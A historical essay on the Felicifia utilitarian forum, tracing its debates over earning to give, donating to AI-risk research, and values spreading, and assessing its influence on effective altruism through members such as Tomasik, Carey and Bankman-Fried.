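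By then an organization, 80,000 Hours, supported the idea. A 2011 post on an Oxford ethics blog, *banking as an ethical career*, reported that more than 40 people had joined it. The post also argued that bankers have more flexibility than charity workers. Some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others, and a banker can choose to fund only the very best, while a charity worker has far fewer employers to choose from.

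### The Singularity Institute

Tomasik recalled in 2010 that members of Old Felicifia had already discussed AI as a threat to human survival. On the new board, the subject came up because he had money to give away. In *Charities*, Tomasik (2009) announced on 5 July that he planned to donate at least $15,000 a year and asked where it should go. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals but knew of no organization that did so. He gave Vegan Outreach (which hands out leaflets on farm animals), campaigns for less painful slaughter, and the Singularity Institute as examples of where the money could go.

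Tomasik tried to quantify the first two. He had estimated that a dollar to Vegan Outreach prevents between 2 and 358 slaughters. A US law protecting chickens might affect 200 billion birds over twenty years and make each death a quarter less painful, equivalent to preventing 50 billion slaughters. If $10 million raised the law's chances by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters (50 billion × 0.5 ÷ 10 million). He had no such estimate for the Singularity Institute and wasn't sure what a donation to it would accomplish.

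Two weeks later, after a good deal of private email, Tomasik was leaning towards the institute. On 19 July he opened a separate thread inviting members to tell him why it was not the best charity for a utilitarian. He argued first that a small improvement in understanding can overturn a donor's priorities, as had happened to him when he realized that animals feel pain, and that research might reveal other sufferers nobody has thought of. His second argument was that humans might one day affect far more minds than the Earth will ever hold. The chance is small, but the expected value could still be enormous, by the same reasoning he applied to insects. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of helping 10<sup>20</sup> minds gives an expected 10<sup>11</sup> minds helped, more than ten times the number of people alive. Tomasik granted that the institute would probably have little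 influence and that a "friendly" AI, one with goals that suit humanity, would almost certainly never be built, but he thought the stakes outweighed these doubts.

Tomasik worried mainly about what would happen if the research succeeded. People who build a friendly AI might admire untouched nature, or might not think much about animals, and the AI could then fill the universe with wildlife. Given his steep exchange rate, that could be worse than having no AI at all. So he asked at what point it becomes better to spread one's own values than to fund research for people who may not share them. His answer at the time was that the institute's staff were much closer to utilitarianism than the general public, and that he had arranged for his money to fund a project on preventing vast amounts of suffering. By mid-August he had committed himself for a year.

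Arepo replied in the original thread with a list of reasons to discount the institute's value, and gave a multiplier for each. The staff might overestimate the threat (× 2/3). Real AIs might differ so much from the ones they imagined that their solutions would be useless (× 1/3). Rich supporters might fund the work anyway (× 1/8). The best response to AI might turn out to be worth less per dollar than work on other problems (× 1/100). Leaving out one item about God, Arepo's sixteen discounts multiply to about one in 29 million. Arepo acknowledged that some of them overlap, which makes the product too low, and presented the figures as plausible guesses. Arepo argued that every uncertain step a project depends on reduces its value, and that the institute's work depended on many, including some nobody had thought of, while a charity that treats blindness depends on only a few.

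Tomasik answered that even a multiplier of 10<sup>-15</sup> would leave the far future well ahead, because the number of beings at stake is so large. Arepo had asked what figure the discounts were supposed to modify, but Tomasik did not supply one, so neither could show whether the discounts were large enough to change that conclusion. Carey thought Arepo had made a strong case, and disliked seeing the institute promoted in utilitarianism's name.

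In a later exchange, a critic asked whether anyone can judge such research before it is done. Like the critic, Arepo thought highly of arguments from authority and worried about peak oil, so the two were almost certainly the same person.

The critic argued that an organization asked to rank causes will overrate itself. Nobody can know what a piece of research is worth until they know its conclusions, the critic added, and by then it no longer needs funding. The critic also argued that more is known about nearer problems such as climate change, and that solving them might leave a richer world better able to study the distant ones.

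The member who replied pointed out that every grant application poses the same dilemma. A funder can judge the importance of a sample of the institute's work and predict the quality of the next paper. Economic growth might itself increase the risk of extinction. The member conceded that the institute might be too fond of clever paradoxes, and that spending a huge part of humanity's resources on such questions might be unjustified. But the world was then spending almost nothing on them, and the institute cost little even compared with research on happiness. This neglectedness argument supports a small first grant much better than it supports making the institute a donor's only charity.

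Outside the forum, Karnofsky reached a similar verdict to Arepo's. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he compared giving to it with falling for "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying for. Nick Beckstead replied that a vote in a swing state might have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a mugging. He argued that a one-in-10-million chance of cutting existential risk by 1% should likewise be worth considering. Karnofsky, however, could not confidently put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

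The dispute was still going in 2015, when Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* took up an objection by the journalist Dylan Matthews. He doubted that anybody could tell whether a donation cuts the risk by 10<sup>-17</sup> or by 10<sup>-65</sup>. If the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the first donation saves 10<sup>35</sup> of them and the second saves practically none.

"Astronomical Waste", a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that because the future could hold so many people, making human survival slightly more likely matters more than speeding up progress. The argument was keeping one Felicifia member, utilitymonster, up at night. utilitymonster suspected that it was flawed, but admitted to a less flattering motive for resisting it: helping the world's poorest looks noble, whereas devotion to "sci-fi-sounding scenarios just makes you sound crazy". Tomasik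 passed on a friend's reply that the world has hardly ever prepared for important problems more than a decade ahead, so its neglect of this one is little evidence that the problem isn't real.

DanielLC offered the doomsday argument as a rebuttal. If trillions of trillions of people were still to come, anyone alive today would be among the very earliest people, so a total that large is unlikely. DanielLC calculated that, even allowing for as many as 10<sup>50</sup> people, the expected number is only around fifty times the number who have lived so far. That would remove most of the astronomical stakes. Tomasik took the puzzle as a reason to fund more research on such arguments, which the institute was doing.

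Opinion on the forum seems to have moved in the institute's favour. In July 2011 LadyMorgana, a member from Brighton and Oxford, was surprised by Carey's old complaint, because she and many utilitarians she knew considered supporting the institute very utilitarian. Tomasik, meanwhile, had become less favourable to it. He was giving Vegan Outreach about $15,000 a year, the most his employer would match, and saving the rest for projects that no charity yet funded, such as paying students to study whether insects suffer.

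### Values or survival?

Tomasik eventually developed his 2009 worry into an argument for values spreading, which means trying to improve the far future by changing what people care about instead of making survival more likely. In *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) argued that values spreading is often the better choice.

A calculation shows why improving the future might matter more than making survival more likely. Let p be the chance that humanity survives and v the value of the future if it does, on a scale where the best possible future scores 100. The expected value is p × v. Suppose p is 80% and v is only 5, because few people want what a utilitarian wants. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, while raising v by one point adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, sixteen times as much. If v is −5, because suffering outweighs happiness, raising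 p does harm, but raising v by one point still adds 0.8.

The result depends on how hard each factor is to change. If raising v by a point costs more than sixteen times as much as raising p by a point, money is better spent on survival in the first case. Changes in values also have to last, and advocates of other values will be promoting their own.

Tomasik cared mostly about preventing terrible experiences, but he addressed the argument to people who also wanted to create pleasure. He said they should promote utilitronium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Arepo broadly agreed, but thought "values spreading" was too narrow a name for work that improves life if humanity survives. Arepo suggested that spreading a kind habit might also improve life, if each person who picks it up passes it on to more than one other. Arepo wondered whether the first person to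 hold a door open for someone had done more good than anybody else in history. Tomasik replied that people already approve of holding doors, whereas hardly anyone wants utilitronium, so advocating utilitronium directly probably achieves more per dollar.

Hedonic Treader preferred to drop the word "utilitronium", and perhaps "utilitarianism" as well, and talk instead about simulated people doing things they love on cheap computers, but admitted that most people reject even that. Part of the trouble was the "repugnant conclusion", the implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Hedonic Treader thought that people picture the larger population as miserable, and found that a diagram in an online encyclopedia showed it with less total happiness than the smaller one, when the argument requires it to have more. The encyclopedia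 soon corrected the diagram. Stafforini added that every rival theory has implications at least as bad. The replies were mostly about how to present utilitarian values, and hardly touched on how much advocacy can change the far future.

The philosopher William MacAskill took up the same question in a series of essays, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). He supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while perfecting the future would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. He still puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark", because improving the future is probably harder.

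## How much did Felicifia shape effective altruism, and what can its archive show?

Felicifia's members are easier to trace into effective altruism than its ideas. Several of the most frequent posters went on to start organizations. Tomasik co-founded what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Carey started the Effective Altruism Forum. Hurford, who later took the surname Wildeford, co-wrote the results of the first survey of effective altruists and then co-founded the research organization Rethink Priorities. In that 2014 survey, 813 respondents counted themselves members of the movement, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

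Stafforini was a less prolific regular, with a lifetime total of 177 posts shown beside his name in the thread *Suggested list of readings for utilitarian landing page*. He later wrote much of the EA Forum's wiki. Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Cooper's later career is harder to document, but Anthis lists both Cooper and Ruairí Donnelly among the people who stayed involved after 2012. Donnelly may be the Irish member who emailed strangers about insects, since their first names match, but Anthis does not give forum names.

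Carl Shulman and Michael Dickens also took part in Felicifia, but how much they wrote there is unclear. Dickens became known for essays on choosing between causes and charities. According to the EA Forum, Shulman was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and directed careers research at 80,000 Hours. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and advised Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders.

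Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can and co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, was an occasional poster. He joined on 11 October 2008, six days after the administrators, and wrote eight posts. In one, *My Doctoral Thesis* (Ord 2009), he shared his dissertation because several members had asked for it. He argued that consequentialists should judge acts, motives, ways of making decisions and everything else by their results. Someone may therefore do more good by not calculating before every act. Arepo pinned the thread and later posted objections. Arepo thought that even a person who sees somebody drowning should calculate a little, because otherwise they might dive in without noticing the lifejacket nearby.

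People who only read the board left no profile behind.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

The most famous person to have used Felicifia is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 he was serving a 25-year sentence for fraud and conspiracy.

Bankman-Fried described his time on the forum in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, some months before FTX collapsed. His parents had been interested in utilitarianism since before he was born, and he arrived at university a utilitarian "in theory", without having done much about it. Factory farming was the first problem that seemed concrete to him, and reading blogs about it led him to Felicifia, probably in 2011. He called it "a pretty cool place" and said that it began to introduce him to people who later joined effective altruism. But he dated his real entry into the movement to a lunch with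 William MacAskill, who had emailed him unexpectedly. Neither could remember how MacAskill had got his name.

In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said he was giving a careers talk in Boston in 2012 and somebody put him in touch with Bankman-Fried. He guessed that this was because Bankman-Fried had been "quite active" on a forum for people interested in utilitarian ethics, where he had joined discussions of career choice and earning to give. MacAskill did not name the forum, but Felicifia fits the description.

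It is uncertain how active Bankman-Fried was on Felicifia. In April 2022 the EA Forum's wiki called him a "regular visitor" and cited the interview, in which he did not say how often he visited. Arepo appears to have removed the sentence in November 2023, according to the EA Forum's revision log. None of these accounts gives his user name, which anyone would need to count his posts.

If MacAskill's guess is right, Felicifia helped introduce Bankman-Fried to effective altruism. He became one of the movement's largest donors, and his fraud later became its worst scandal. Neither MacAskill nor Bankman-Fried connected the forum with the fraud, and Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian when he found it.

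### Anthis and Carey on the forum's influence

Anthis was one of the young people who came to effective altruism through the board, and writes of having started the thread "Utilitarian careers?", which makes Anthis the high-school student who posted as WeAreNow. In the 2022 history, Anthis describes effective altruism as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four overlapping communities:

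- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong
- GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that became its partner
- Felicifia
- Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, all based in Oxford

Anthis lists the communities by founding date, not importance, but gives Felicifia the most space and uses the heading "Felicifia and other proto-EA communities" for those years.

In *Comments on Jacy Reese Anthis' "Some early history of EA"*, Carey (2022) accepted the list of four but objected to the impression it left. Carey had helped run Felicifia for four years and "would love to take credit", but ranked its role third or fourth. Most of the movement's central institutions came from Oxford, and the next largest share from GiveWell. Carey compared Felicifia to the EA Forum of 2022, which connects people in places with no local organization and produces some interesting ideas,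 but "is not where most of the work gets done".

Anthis agreed in reply that the Oxford groups had played a larger part, and said the emphasis on Felicifia came from having been there and from how little others had written about it. So Anthis and Carey disagree less about the facts than about how much attention the forum deserves. Readers can still check Carey's ranking against the people Felicifia recruited, the ideas that began there and the institutions its members built.

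Felicifia seems to have influenced effective altruism most through its members. Anthis names sixteen people who were active on the forum and stayed in the movement, a large number for such a small board. The EA Forum's history gives the same sixteen names in the same order, so it is not independent evidence. The list also mixes people whom Felicifia may have recruited with people who were already committed. Ord was writing a thesis on consequentialism when he joined, and Tomasik had published his argument for earning to give the year before the board opened. Felicifia is more likely to have recruited Carey, Anthis and Hurford, since Carey was new to utilitarianism and Anthis was still at school.

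Anthis chose the names in 2022, knowing who had become prominent. Carey's farewell post of October 2012 is a useful check. In it, Carey thanked twenty members who had been a pleasure to get to know, most of whom did not yet have careers. They include Tomasik, Hurford and Stafforini, but also DanielLC, Rehoot, Nap and Gedusa, who are not on Anthis's list by name. Ord, MacAskill, Shulman and Bankman-Fried are not named in the post, though some of the sixteen people on Anthis's list may appear under pseudonyms. The post is probably closer to the forum's daily life, while Anthis's list better reflects what the movement later gained from the forum.

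On ideas the evidence is more mixed, as the dates of four of them show.

| Idea | On Felicifia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Earning to give | Careers thread, January 2010 | Tomasik's newspaper article, 2007; 80,000 Hours, February 2011 |
| The poor meat eater problem | Östman's thread, October 2009 | No earlier explicit statement known |
| Comparing causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness | EmbraceUnity's three terms, 2009 | Miller's blog, 2008; Karnofsky, 2013 |
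| A public pledge to give 10% of income | Ord's draft, reposted April 2009 | Giving What We Can, November 2009 |

Only the poor meat eater problem seems to have started on Felicifia. Members developed the case for earning to give there, but Tomasik had brought it with him. The similarity between EmbraceUnity's terms and Karnofsky's is probably a coincidence. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours, said that effective altruism eventually adopted many of the ideas people discussed on the forum. As one of Anthis's sixteen, he was in a position to know, but he gave no examples.

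The pledge, by contrast, came to the forum from Oxford. Arepo (2009) reposted Ord's introduction to Giving What We Can in *An even more ambitious pledge*, seven months before the organisation launched. Ord had calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats cataracts, had received £24 million by the time it cured its millionth person of blindness, or £24 a person. An academic with an average salary of £40,000 who lived on about £10,000 could give away £29,000 a year after tax. Over 35 years that comes to just over £1 million, enough to cure 42,000 people. The minimum in the draft pledge was lower, at 10% of income until retirement.

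The thread then went three years without a reply. In July 2012, a week after joining the board, Hurford wrote that Ord's words had "really touched me" and matched Hurford's own reasons for giving. Arepo warned against treating the figures "too reverently", because organizing an eye programme costs more than the operations alone. Hurford's reply is a rare written record of what a thread did for a reader. It also fits Carey's comparison well, since a student in Ohio was reading an Oxford philosopher's argument on a board run by volunteers.

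Carey is clearly right about institutions. GiveWell predated the new board. Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, and within a year 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million. MacAskill and Ben Todd soft-launched 80,000 Hours in February 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism followed as the umbrella for both Oxford groups. Ord's eight posts are weak grounds for crediting any of this to Felicifia. The forum's regulars started most of their organizations later, when the movement already had a name, including Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute, which Anthis founded to study how people come to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings.

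Carey's second criticism is harder to test. Carey suspected that more of the important ideas and major contributors had started on Baum's group blog than on the board that replaced it. If so, both sides of the argument have been looking mainly at the wrong version of Felicifia, and the blog left a much smaller record.

### What survives

Baum kept files from Old Felicifia, and Baum and Evans used them to make the short-lived copy of 2012. Some of its links were broken because nobody had saved the whole site. In 2018 Tomasik rebuilt the copy with simpler formatting to make it less error-prone and easier to maintain. It is still incomplete, and in 2020 the public web archives held only a minority of the old posts. If a 2007 thread on earning to give is missing, for example, finding it could change the table above.

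New Felicifia is much better preserved. The site had been unreliable for years and by May 2020 had been unreachable for several months. Anthis dates the loss to 2018, so the site may have gone offline more than once. Louis Francini then published an archive that was easier to browse than the Internet Archive's scattered copies. Its static pages are on GitHub, a code-hosting site, where anyone can download the whole collection. Besides the threads, the archive has an index of each member's posts. The index for spindoctor lists 28 threads, on subjects from fox hunting to why the utilitarian movement was so small.

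The EA Forum's *Felicifia* entry calls this archive complete, which is fair for the public threads but not for everything they linked to. Ord's thesis was on his own website, and he told members he would probably take it down soon because some publishers required it. The thread preserves the abstract and the argument that followed, but not the thesis.

Post dates and wording are the archive's most reliable evidence, and they can correct later accounts. The EA Forum's history cites the pledge thread as something Ord wrote on Felicifia in 2007, but the archive shows that Arepo posted it on 6 April 2009. Arepo thought the text had first appeared as a Facebook note that Ord later deleted, so 2007 may be when Ord wrote it. Anthis's account of the careers thread also differs slightly from the archive. He recalls that members set out three paths: professional philanthropy, direct service and movement-building.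 The three options in utilitymonster's reply were making money, influencing people and research.

The profile details shown with a post need more caution, because the forum software attached a member's latest profile to all their posts. Hurford's message of 15 October 2012, volunteering to help run the board, has the signature "Felicifia Head Admin", a job Hurford did not yet have. A location may likewise be where a member lived years after writing the post.

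Public threads also do not show how people reached decisions. Hurford got the job after "offline discussions" that Tomasik mentioned but did not describe. The threads likewise do not show who put MacAskill in touch with Bankman-Fried. If a forum member did, it was probably by email or private message.

Influence is harder still to establish, because a thread's early date shows only that somebody had an idea first. To show that the idea spread, a historian would need a later author who cites the thread, a letter that mentions it, or a reader who says what it changed, as Hurford did. A lack of posts or replies proves little either way, since Bankman-Fried might have read hundreds of threads without posting, and a thread with no replies might have persuaded someone who never signed up.

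Some of the missing evidence may survive in one of Evans's old backups, because phpBB stores private messages in the same database as public posts. But members wrote those messages expecting them to stay private.
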